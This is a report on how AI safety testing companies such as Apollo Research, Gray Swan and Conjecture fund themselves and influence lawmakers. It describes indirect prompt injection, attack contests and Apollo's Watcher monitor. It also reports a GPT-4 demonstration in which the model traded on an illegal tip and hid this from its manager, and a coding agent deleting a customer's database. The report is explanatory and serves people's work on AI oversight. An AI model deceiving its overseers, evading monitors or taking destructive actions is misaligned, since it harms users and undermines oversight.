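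Developers' fees appear not to have covered Apollo Research's early costs. In May 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported two commercial contracts and money from seven philanthropic sources. By December it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft, but it was still looking for donors who would regularly give at least a million dollars, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. Demand has since grown, and when Apollo became a company in January 2026, one reason it gave was that a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand.

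### Dependence on a few buyers

Training a frontier model costs so much that only a handful of companies do it, and testers share these few customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all worked with Apollo, Gray Swan and Irregular. A tester that loses a contract can't easily replace it.

Suppose a testing company has four developers as customers, each paying $1 million a year, and spends $3.5 million a year, mostly on salaries, leaving a profit of $500,000. If one developer takes the work in-house, revenue falls to $3 million and the company loses $500,000 a year. To break even, it must raise its prices to the other three by a sixth, lay off staff or find a fifth frontier developer, which may not exist. Each customer can work this out, so each has some power over the price and terms even if nobody mentions leaving.

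Testers have some leverage over developers. If a developer has relied on a tester's results in several system cards, dropping the tester would be conspicuous. Very few people have the skills to test models, and a good tester learns things from one model that help with the next. Still, a small tester may not survive losing a large developer, which can do without any particular tester. The simplest way for a tester to reduce this dependence is to sell something to other customers too.

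### Ordinary businesses

A business that lets AI agents read its files and send its emails has more immediate worries than scheming. An agent may delete a database or publish a password. Someone may also hide instructions on a web page to get the agent to follow them instead of its user's, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

Gray Swan sells protection against such attacks. Its co-founders, Matt Fredrikson, now the chief executive, and Zico Kolter, have spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. Their team published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for harmful output and dangerous knowledge before it had a product, according to Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan*.

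Gray Swan's business now has three connected parts. Arena, which opened in September 2024, hosts its public contests. Gray Swan records the contestants' attacks and uses them to train the other two products, Shade and Cygnal. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system before it is deployed. Cygnal is a filter that runs alongside the deployed system and blocks dangerous behaviour according to rules the customer sets. An attack that a contestant invents against a frontier model can therefore help protect an insurer's customer-service agent, for example.

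Arena has had to change as models have improved. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first contest even the best-defended models were usually broken within about a day, and the top contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for it. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the contestant has to plant the attack somewhere the agent will look. Fewer people can do this, so Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to maintain its supply of attackers.

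Prize money is one of the few public figures in this business. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for the October 2026 contest. By December, Gray Swan had paid out over $1 million across 19 contests in which people attacked 147 models, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. This money goes to the contestants, so it is a poor measure of what Gray Swan earns.

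Link (2026) reports in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, counting both AI developers and other businesses. Madrona, one of the two firms that led Gray Swan's $40 million funding round in May 2026, claims in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that the company's annual recurring revenue (subscription income at its current yearly rate) grew more than tenfold in two quarters. Madrona gives no dollar figure, so revenue could have grown from $100,000 to $1 million or from $2 million to $20 million. Madrona also names five AI developers among the customers. If Gray Swan has only slightly more than 20 customers, these developers make up about a quarter of them and possibly a much larger share of revenue.

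### Apollo's Watcher

Apollo reached ordinary businesses later. Its researchers had been studying how models deceive people for two years when ordinary users began to encounter milder versions of the same failures in 2025. One coding agent, for example, deleted a customer's database. Hobbhahn (2026), in *The case for AGI safety products*, argued that a company could now solve a problem many customers have and learn from it how to catch rarer and more dangerous behaviour. In February 2026, Apollo announced Watcher and a partnership with Tailscale. Tailscale's gateway collects the logs of an organisation's AI agents, and Watcher analyses them. Apollo was still looking for partners to help develop Watcher at the time.

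Watcher has two modes. One lets a security team search everything its agents have done. The other, Watcher Live, checks each action before the agent carries it out, in up to three steps. Fixed rules first settle the obvious cases, such as reading a file. A cheap AI model then checks the remaining actions and passes doubtful ones to a more capable model, which scores them from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation). If an action scores above a threshold the customer can change, Watcher stops it or asks the user about it.

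Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that, of every 10,000 actions, the rules settle about 5,500, the cheap model passes about 600 on to the next step, and Watcher blocks fewer than 10. The extra AI use adds 3 to 5 per cent to the cost of running the agent. In Apollo's tests, Watcher caught 92.9 per cent of high-severity actions and blocked none of the harmless ones. All the high-severity actions it missed were in the lowest of the three high-severity grades. Apollo built these tests by inserting failures into records of real coding sessions, so a customer with different software and habits might get different results.

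Individual developers can use Watcher for free. Larger organisations have to contact Apollo for an enterprise version, and Apollo publishes neither its price nor the revenue from it. A free product can spread quickly among engineers, some of whom will persuade their employers to pay. It also brings in examples of agents misbehaving in real work, which Apollo's researchers can use even if few customers pay.

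Apollo wants Watcher to make it less dependent on frontier developers, but it remains tied to them in several ways. Watcher Live was built first for two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and by default it uses one model from each company to judge the agents' actions. Apollo also tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review for the two companies, and both do much the same job as Watcher. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore Apollo's customers, suppliers and competitors. Either company could make Watcher less useful by improving its own monitor, perhaps with Apollo's advice.

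The best commercial argument for independent safety vendors is that customers may not want a developer to check its own work. White Circle, which raised $11 million in 2026 to monitor AI in workplaces, asks buyers, "Why would you trust Anthropic to judge Anthropic's model outputs?" (Fortune, 2026). A business that uses agents from several developers may also prefer one monitor for all of them.

It isn't yet clear how much businesses will pay. Hobbhahn says computer security accounts for about 5 to 10 per cent of spending on information technology, and thinks AI safety could take as large a share of its own market. But he says the share could be much smaller if AI turns out to be easy to control, and that broad demand for monitors "has not yet been verified in practice". Apollo also concedes that buyers struggle to put a value on avoiding a disaster. CyberMaterial reports that vendors at the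 RSA Conference, a large security trade fair, said their customers mostly used AI security tools to monitor and had not yet let them block anything on a large scale, which suggests many are still paying to find out whether they have a problem.

Some readers of Hobbhahn's essay questioned whether these products help with safety. One, who was considering building monitors himself, worried that they mostly make AI agents reliable enough for commercial use, making AI development more profitable and therefore faster. He suggested asking whether a developer that cared only about money would build the same thing. Apollo replied that a monitor might make ordinary programmers more productive but would do little to speed up development of the most advanced models, which hundreds of people already work on full time. The reply is plausible for a small company. If monitors became as common as antivirus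 software, businesses would presumably trust agents with much more, and the reader's worry would carry more weight.

Another reader thought that founders should build whatever sells and return to safety once they have money and staff. Many start-ups succeed this way, but it exposes founders to the pull towards profit that Hobbhahn has described.

### Governments

Governments buy tests because they need to know what AI models can do without relying entirely on developers' claims, and few civil servants can build the tests. By May 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had contracted Apollo to develop evaluations of deception. Apollo did not publish the contract's value. In 2025 the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six parts, including one on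 loss of control.

The British institute has also worked with Gray Swan on a contest in which people attacked AI agents. According to Gray Swan, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined as sponsors and helped raise the prizes to $170,000. Companies therefore sometimes help pay for tests that involve a government.

Public contracts have some advantages over developers' contracts. A government has no model to sell, and a tester can cite the work to other officials as evidence of its competence. But government purchasing is slow, budgets change with ministers, and the sums are small compared with what investors put into these companies. The €9 million is about a quarter of what Gray Swan raised in its last funding round. For now, this income can support a research team but is unlikely to satisfy venture investors.

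Interest from officials doesn't necessarily bring in money. Apollo planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, citing significantly increased US government interest, but the office's purpose is to explain risks and develop policy.

### Sale to a larger company

Larger companies buy many security start-ups. Within about nineteen months, they bought three that sold testing or protection for AI. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, whose software tested AI models for weaknesses and filtered their inputs and outputs. In January 2025 Cisco launched AI Defense, a security product that uses the start-up's technology. Check Point, an Israeli security company, announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera, a Swiss maker of filters against prompt injection, and planned to build a centre for AI security around Lakera's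 team.

In the third case, the buyer was a frontier developer. Promptfoo started in 2024 as a free, open-source tool for testing AI applications, and the company later sold a paid version to security teams at large businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and manage AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI intended to use Promptfoo for automatic attack tests and for reports that let customers trace what happened, and that it promised to keep improving the open-source tool.

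The sale may bring Promptfoo's tests to many more businesses than the start-up could have reached alone. But businesses that chose Promptfoo because it was independent of AI developers have lost that benefit, especially if the agents they test come from OpenAI. Other developers may also hesitate to share weaknesses in their models with a rival's subsidiary. The open-source version reduces these problems because anyone can inspect the tests or develop them separately.

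Such sales remain a small share of deals in the security industry. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Start-ups sell partly because investors want their money back, and partly because a buyer like Cisco already has contracts with most of the businesses they want to reach. These three start-ups sold ordinary business security. Apollo, Gray Swan and Irregular, which test frontier models, remain independent, and they could lose other developers as customers if one developer bought them. This may make them less attractive to buy, or lead them to sell to a company that doesn't develop AI, such as a security or certification company.

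### How much of the demand depends on law?

| Product | Who pays | What the law contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, automatic attack tests and agent monitors (Cygnal, Shade, Watcher) | Mostly businesses that use AI | Little so far; customers want to avoid leaks and broken systems |
| Evaluations of frontier models | Frontier developers, governments | Developers bought them before any law asked for them, but safety laws give them another reason to |
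| Insurance against AI failures | Businesses that sell or use AI | Courts and liability rules make failures expensive |
| Formal audits of compliance with an AI safety law | Developers that the law covers | Creates the whole market |

Gray Swan has put itself in the first row. In July 2024, while California's legislators were debating SB 1047, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor and that its business did not depend on the bill. The governor vetoed the bill two months later and Gray Swan kept growing, which supports the statement. But its 2026 funding announcement mentions tightening regulation worldwide as one thing that makes unprotected AI more expensive, so regulation could still increase its sales.

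Apollo's evaluations are harder to classify. OpenAI let Apollo test its o1 model in 2024, though no law required it. In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) warned that evaluators without deeper access to models might soon be unable to support rigorous safety claims, and that this could undermine the aims of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The warning may well be correct, and it also gives regulators a reason to want more of the evaluations Apollo sells.

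In its May 2026 update, Apollo made evaluations of current models the second priority of its scheming research, because they can't show what the next generation will do. Its first priority is now studying how scheming arises during training, which is harder to sell as individual tests and requires much more access. Apollo's pilot of embedded evaluators at OpenAI provides such access, but only under an agreement between the two companies. OpenAI can decline to renew it when the four-month pilot ends, unless a law or a lasting contract requires the arrangement.

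## How do small companies reach lawmakers and regulators?

Companies like Apollo have safety and business reasons to want laws that require outside testing. They can't afford a team of lobbyists, so they mostly use channels that take staff time.

### Why officials listen to small companies

Governments need outside help writing rules as well as building tests, partly because AI companies pay far more for people who have trained or tested large models. GovAI, a British research centre for AI policy, describes a shortage of expertise in the institutions that have to deal with AI, and reports that companies and governments increasingly asked its researchers for advice in 2025. GovAI runs fellowships that train people for this work, so it benefits if officials believe there is a shortage. But governments also pay Apollo and others to build tests for them, which suggests the shortage is real.

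Officials have reason to doubt frontier developers' advice, even though developers know their own models best, because a strict rule can delay a developer's next release. Apollo Research made this argument early in 2024 in a written comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. It urged NIST to promote testing by people "not employed by or otherwise beholden to" the developer. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two fatal crashes led investigators to criticise how much safety checking the regulator had left to the manufacturer. It also warned that developers who know a tester's methods may, even unintentionally, train a model to pass the test while the danger remains. Apollo now takes fees from several developers, so officials can fairly ask whether it is beholden to them.

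A small testing company can also get officials' attention by demonstrating how a model fails. At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Apollo presented an experiment in which GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio. The model traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager. A minister can quickly follow this without knowing how the model works, which probably helps explain how a company founded that year got into the summit. But a vivid example can make a failure seem common. Apollo itself warned in a comment to NIST that searching for failures this way shows that a model can do something, not how likely it is to do it in ordinary use.

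### Consultations, hearings and expert groups

Agencies preparing rules or guidance often publish a list of questions that anyone may answer by a deadline. In December 2023, NIST asked for advice on the tasks that President Biden's executive order on AI had given it. Apollo sent more than 14 pages defining terms such as evaluation and auditing, describing how to run a good test and setting out what access testers need. It asked NIST to lead work on international standards for evaluations and on requirements for the organisations that run them. It also wanted a government agency to collect reports of AI failures and use them to check which evaluators had missed a danger.

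Filing a response like this is free and may take only a week or two of a researcher's time, especially if the company can reuse published work. But an agency that is only gathering information doesn't have to answer the comments or act on them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than a year after Apollo replied. A company with one or two policy staff can't answer every consultation, so it has to guess which ones will matter.

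Apollo's comment also shows how hard it can be for officials to classify a dual-track company. It described Apollo as a start-up and said that clear standards would help small businesses and make investment less risky. Four months later, Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) described it as a non-profit. Both descriptions had some basis, since Apollo sold tests while working under a fiscal sponsor.

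Small companies can reach legislators directly by testifying at committee hearings. Witnesses submit a written statement, speak for a few minutes and answer questions in public. This takes perhaps a week of a senior person's time, plus travel. Committee staff choose the witnesses, so they have to know about a company first, often from a private meeting. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, testified to the US Senate in September 2026 on AI systems that hide their aims. In the House of Representatives, witnesses from outside government must disclose recent federal contracts and payments from foreign governments that relate to the hearing. The form doesn't cover payments from AI developers.

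Expert groups draft the details that legislators leave out of a law. Apollo Research joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that advised NIST. Through it, Apollo joined NIST's working groups on generative AI risks, capability evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and security. Apollo's *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem* calls standards "an effective lever" for steering national and international rules. A standard begins as voluntary guidance, but regulators and large customers may later expect companies to follow it. Membership takes far more time than a written comment, because the groups meet for months and the members who attend regularly have the most say. A company of twenty people probably can't send a different specialist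 to each of four groups, as a large company can.

The EU used a similar method to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT can meet their duties under the AI Act. The process had nearly a thousand participants and ran from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts led four working groups and published three drafts, and participants commented on each in writing and in online meetings. Joining was free, so a small company with specialist knowledge had a real chance to change the wording, but developers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. The final chapter on safety calls for developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. This clause matters a great deal to companies that sell evaluations, but that doesn't prove they were responsible for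 it.

Some expert work has more influence on opinion than on rules. Charlotte Stix, Apollo's chief governance officer, led the chapter on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by researchers for governments. Civil servants who have never heard of Apollo may use that chapter to brief ministers.

### Briefings, research and a Washington office

A company can also ask for a meeting, or wait until an official asks for one. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes private demonstrations, briefing papers and advice given on request. Over a few months, Apollo's staff met members of the EU AI Office, the British and Korean AI safety bodies, US intelligence officers, the State Department, aides on three congressional committees, British MPs and members of the House of Lords. ControlAI, the advocacy group linked to Conjecture, also briefs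 legislators. A meeting may take an afternoon, but staff also have to prepare the demonstration, update it as models change and travel to several capitals.

Officials may remember a private demonstration better than a report, and they can ask questions they wouldn't ask in public. But nobody from a developer or a rival company is there to object if the presenter exaggerates. Officials without technical staff want these briefings because they lack the expertise themselves, so they may not notice the exaggeration.

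Published research can reach officials the company never meets, and other experts can check it. Apollo writes much of its research for a particular reader. Its paper on internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models before or without releasing them, led to a separate memo on whether the EU's AI Act covers that use. For the US Department of War, Apollo presented scheming as a sign that a model isn't reliable or governable enough, because the government's AI Action Plan already included reliability and governability as principles. It then recommended tests that the department could add to its existing procedures. Apollo therefore only had to persuade defence officials that scheming affected something they were already supposed to check.

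The research takes months, and Apollo has partly relied on philanthropic money to fund it. Its effect on policy is hard to determine. Apollo says its research has informed legislative frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic, but doesn't identify the clauses in its overview. Officials often use ideas without citing a source, so the claim could be impossible to check even if it is true.

Apollo Research said its planned Washington office would focus on what scheming, loss of control and internal deployment mean for government purchasing and national security. Staff based in Washington can meet an aide at short notice, while the aide is still drafting a clause. An office is also the most expensive of these channels. Salaries, benefits and rent for two or three policy staff would probably total between $500,000 and $1 million a year, a large sum for a company whose first grant was about $1.5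 million.

### Staff who move between companies and government

Small companies can reach lawmakers by hiring people who have worked in government and know whom to call and when a draft can still be changed. Before she joined Apollo, Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published its ethics guidelines two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Hiring her gave Apollo knowledge of Brussels that a small company could hardly have gained otherwise.

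People also move from companies into government, where safety institutes recruit from the same small group of specialists as testing companies. A company that loses its only policy specialist to a ministry gains a sympathetic official but may have to stop its policy work until it finds a replacement. The public may reasonably worry that the official will favour old colleagues, or that an official who hopes for a job will go easy on a future employer. US law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but they can still explain to a new employer how officials there think.

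Fellowships are a cheaper way to get some of the same experience. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* lists Matteo Pistillo, a senior governance researcher at Apollo, as a fellow. The federation is a think tank, not a government agency, but its fellows learn how to turn research findings into proposals that an agency could adopt.

### What do the disclosure rules reveal?

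In the US, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company with its own lobbyists to register only if it meets two conditions. It must spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and at least one employee must contact officials more than once and spend at least 20 per cent of her working time for the company on lobbying, including preparation. A policy director who works 60 days in a quarter reaches the 20 per cent threshold at 12 days. If she briefs four congressional offices and spends a week preparing, the company doesn't have to register.

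The law also exempts most of the channels described above, including testimony, answers to a published call for comments, and written replies to an official's request for specific information. In government departments, only contact with political appointees and other senior officials counts, so a company could brief NIST's engineers every week without reporting it.

Companies that register to lobby report every three months how much they spent, which bills they discussed and which bodies they contacted. Anthropic's report for the third quarter of 2026 listed the AI provisions of a child safety bill, export controls and a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centres use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The law doesn't require a company to report which side it took or which legislators it met, so a reader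 can't tell whether Anthropic wanted a clause kept or removed.

The European Commission, Parliament and Council share a Transparency Register, where organisations that try to influence EU policy report their yearly lobbying spending as a range and name the laws they work on. Commissioners and Commission managers may meet only registered organisations, and they must publish those meetings. Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings with lobbyists. Technical specialists in the AI Office who aren't managers don't have to, although they may be the ones writing the guidance.

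British rules reveal less about small companies, because the statutory register leaves out firms that lobby on their own behalf. Government departments publish lists of meetings held by ministers and the most senior civil servants, usually with a few words on the subject. MPs and peers don't have to publish their meetings.

| Channel | What outsiders can usually see | What usually stays private |
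|---|---|---|
| Consultation response | The full text in the US; in Britain, sometimes only a summary of all the answers | Later calls and emails |
| Testimony | The statement and a transcript or recording | The talks with committee staff that led to the invitation |
| Expert group | The final document and often the list of members | Who proposed which sentence |
| Private briefing | Some meetings with senior officials; in the US, the subject, if the company has to register | Most meetings with aides and technical staff, and the material shown |
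| Published research | The text | Whether an official used it, unless she cites it |
| Staff moves | The person's career history | Informal advice to old or new colleagues |

Apollo's overview names more of the bodies it has met than these rules would require, but it gives no dates and doesn't report what its staff asked for. In most cases, a company could legally say nothing.

### What large companies spend on lobbying

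Large companies use all of these channels and can also pay for full-time lobbyists. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent another $1.53 million and Anthropic another $2.11 million, bringing Anthropic's nine-month total to $5.64 million, more than three times Apollo's first grant. The largest technology companies spend even more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

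These figures are hard to compare because the companies used different definitions of lobbying. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter under a tax-law definition that also covers lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the narrower definition in the lobbying law. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, but their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the two definitions, but these can't change the sum of the same three reports. POGO probably counted something else as well, such as reports by outside lobbying firms.

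POGO also cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. A large company can have someone follow each important bill from the first draft to the vote, but a small company has to choose two or three and may miss a change to a clause it cares about in another bill.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

The largest sums went to elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, as long as it doesn't give them money or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A social welfare organisation can support the same causes without naming its donors, and many campaigners run both kinds of group.

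Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, wants one light set of federal AI rules to replace stricter state laws. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the news site NOTUS. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that uses FEC filings, puts the total for the super PAC and its affiliates at $80.8 million by late November 2026. This seems to count a $5 million transfer between two of their committees twice, and without the duplicate the total is about $75.8 million. Four people gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

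The tracker counts $37.3 million of spending by the network in 50 races. The largest amount, $8.2 million, went to opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network spent at least $54 million. Part of the difference may be spending on state races, which FEC filings don't cover. For example, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Florida's next governor.

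Anthropic supported the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a social welfare organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards and is linked to three super PACs. Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Observers had widely expected the first donation to pay for election advertising, until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), the super PAC could spend this money on campaigns.

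The restriction matters less if Public First Action would have spent money on public education anyway, because Anthropic's donations then free other donors' money for elections. Axios published *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* at the end of June 2026, when Anthropic had given its first $20 million, about a quarter of that total. Outsiders can't trace much of the rest. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed that the three super PACs had raised $9.2 million but spent $20.8 million. The difference presumably came from the parent organisation, which doesn't have to name its donors.

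Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the elections, so advocates of regulation may have outspent Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the Bores primary, most of it in his favour. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed strong federal regulation of AI companies. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won in November, as did at least 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

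Donations to Leading the Future also caused trouble for its donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter. The super PAC also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not fit its aims well.

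Even so, a company of Apollo's size can't spend on politics at this scale. Leading the Future spent more than five times Apollo's first grant just on opposing Bores. US law also bars foreign companies and federal contractors from giving to super PACs, so a testing company that sells to the US government couldn't donate even if it had the money. Legislators can ignore a small company's briefing at little risk, but if they offend a well-funded super PAC, it may spend millions of dollars on ads against them in the next primary.

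Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks legislators now fear voters' anger about AI more than they fear the industry's spending. If he's right, small companies may find it easier to get meetings, because a legislator who promises safeguards needs someone to explain which ones would work.

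## How did Conjecture combine a business with campaigning?

Conjecture's founders, unlike Apollo's, wanted governments to stop the most ambitious AI projects, and they campaigned publicly for this while seeking investors and customers. The company did much of the campaigning itself at first, but later left most of it to ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, who had led Conjecture's policy work. ControlAI is still campaigning, though Conjecture is now closing.

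### The founders and their investors

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour began with a team of four in late 2021 and announced Conjecture in April 2022. According to a profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, they and most of their early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and released them for anyone to use. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI in 2020. Alfour had led Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed software for the Tezos cryptocurrency.

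Much of the public information about Conjecture's finances comes from its critics. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously on the same forum in June 2023, puts Conjecture's 2022 funding at roughly $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. These investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed that November, also invested.

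Another backer was Ian Hogarth of the European venture firm Plural, which gave the unsolved problem of alignment (getting a powerful AI system to act on human preferences) as a reason for his interest. In June 2023 the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI, with arrangements to manage his conflicts of interest. The appointment still gave an early supporter of Conjecture an important post in a government that Leahy was trying to persuade.

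The founders kept control of the company, which gave them strong protection against investors who might want a quick return. When they announced the company, Leahy told a questioner that they held a supermajority of the votes and controlled the whole board. He said they had told investors they never wanted to give up this control, even if the company went public.

Leahy didn't describe the terms that determined how secure this control was. The critics understood that venture investors owned about a third of the company. If the investors paid $10 million for that third, they valued Conjecture at about $30 million. British law requires 75 per cent of the votes to change a company's articles, its basic rules. With one vote per share, the investors could together have blocked a change but not forced one through. Extra votes on the founders' shares could have removed the investors' power to block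 changes.

Endole, a website that republishes British company filings, lists Leahy as a "person with significant control", which usually means someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or who can appoint most of the board. The listing fits his account but doesn't show exactly how the founders divided the votes.

Founder control protects a company's purpose only as long as the founders stick to it. The critics worried more about this than about the investors, partly because of a secrecy policy that Conjecture published in July 2022 to stop the spread of research that could help people build dangerous AI. Staff might not know what was happening on colleagues' projects, or even that some projects existed, and only Leahy had access to all of them. An employee who suspected that the company was making AI more dangerous would therefore have struggled to check. As far as the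 critics knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could also scrap the policy at any time.

They suggested "springing governance", in which the founders' votes would pass to an independent board after a trigger such as the company's funding exceeding a set amount. Founders and investors would keep their financial stakes. They also compared Conjecture's structure unfavourably with OpenAI's at the time, in which a non-profit controlled the business and limited investors' returns.

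### Research, products and a failed funding round

Conjecture started as a research company. Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* lists its initial topics as new ways of thinking about large language models, large-scale interpretability, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture's best-received work was an essay that compared a language model to a simulator that can play many characters. Staff member Adam Shimi ran Refine, a programme to train independent researchers, though his review suggested that it had missed its goals.

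The team grew from four to at least 22, mostly in 2022. If each person cost $150,000 a year, 22 people would cost $3.3 million a year, and $10 million would last about three years, not counting computing. Conjecture therefore needed more investment or income from customers fairly soon.

Conjecture's leaders began by trying to raise a larger investment round in 2022 from funders sympathetic to effective altruism, presenting the company as an alignment research organisation. The team spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, with up to 11 staff a day in an office shared by many AI safety researchers. In August they discussed their strategy with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who helped choose its grants. The critics report that the round largely failed, with these funders giving much less than Conjecture had asked for. The company then turned back to venture capital, and its hiring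 slowed in 2023.

Conjecture released its first product, Verbalize, in early 2023. It was an online service, sold to individual users, that transcribed recorded speech. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They found Verbalize easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free software such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. Companies such as Otter already sold similar services. Transcription did not require a safety company, so Verbalize could help with safety mainly by funding research.

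The critics also thought that Conjecture's product plans could draw it into the race it wanted to stop. Leahy wanted a steady supply of new products based on the company's own language models. The critics argued that if one sold well, a competitor could copy it using a better model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train more powerful models itself, which would add to the race directly, or pay a frontier developer for access to one, which would help fund the race.

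In November 2022 the company switched to cognitive emulation, its plan to build AI from small steps that people can follow. In theory, it could then run a business by selling reliable, checkable steps, without needing the most powerful model on the market. Longterm Wiki lists a later roadmap for "Cognitive Software", which suggests that the founders still saw a product in the idea. But they withheld technical details under the secrecy policy, and readers who asked for a concrete research path got no answer in the months after the 2023 proposal. The critics couldn't judge whether the plan would work and doubted that it would.

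Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left because of the switch, including Lee Sharkey, who had led some of the company's better-known work on the inner workings of neural networks and went on to help found Apollo Research. The two people behind the simulator essay had already left by the end of 2022. Within about a year of its launch, Conjecture had changed its research plan, lost much of the team behind the old one and started selling a product unrelated to either plan.

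### Leahy's campaigning and the start of ControlAI

Leahy soon became much better known for campaigning than for selling software. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later he signed the one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He gave many interviews, spoke to British policymakers, and tried to persuade researchers at large AI companies.

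The British government invited him to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Shortly beforehand, he warned that the summit might achieve very little and accused AI companies of trying to avoid regulation. By then he was also working with ControlAI, which wanted governments to pause the development of artificial general intelligence. People who followed the field said Conjecture's staff had launched ControlAI and were running it.

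| Person | At Conjecture | At ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti | Led policy work | Founder and chief executive |
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder and chief executive until 2026 | Adviser, then US director |
| Adam Shimi | Ran the Refine programme | Policy researcher |

Because of ControlAI's legal form, Conjecture's investors couldn't own shares in it or earn money by selling it. ControlAI's *About Us* describes the British organisation as a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, and the American one as a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation. The page doesn't mention Conjecture, so readers wouldn't learn from it that the two had shared leaders.

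The clearest public record of ControlAI's money is in the German federal parliament's register of lobbyists. ControlAI's entry (Bundestag, 2026) lists an office in Washington as its address, so it probably covers only the American organisation. ControlAI reported donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 from February to December 2025. Secure Future Research gave at least €110,001 of this for general use, so all other donors, including Conjecture if it gave anything, gave less than €10,000 in total.

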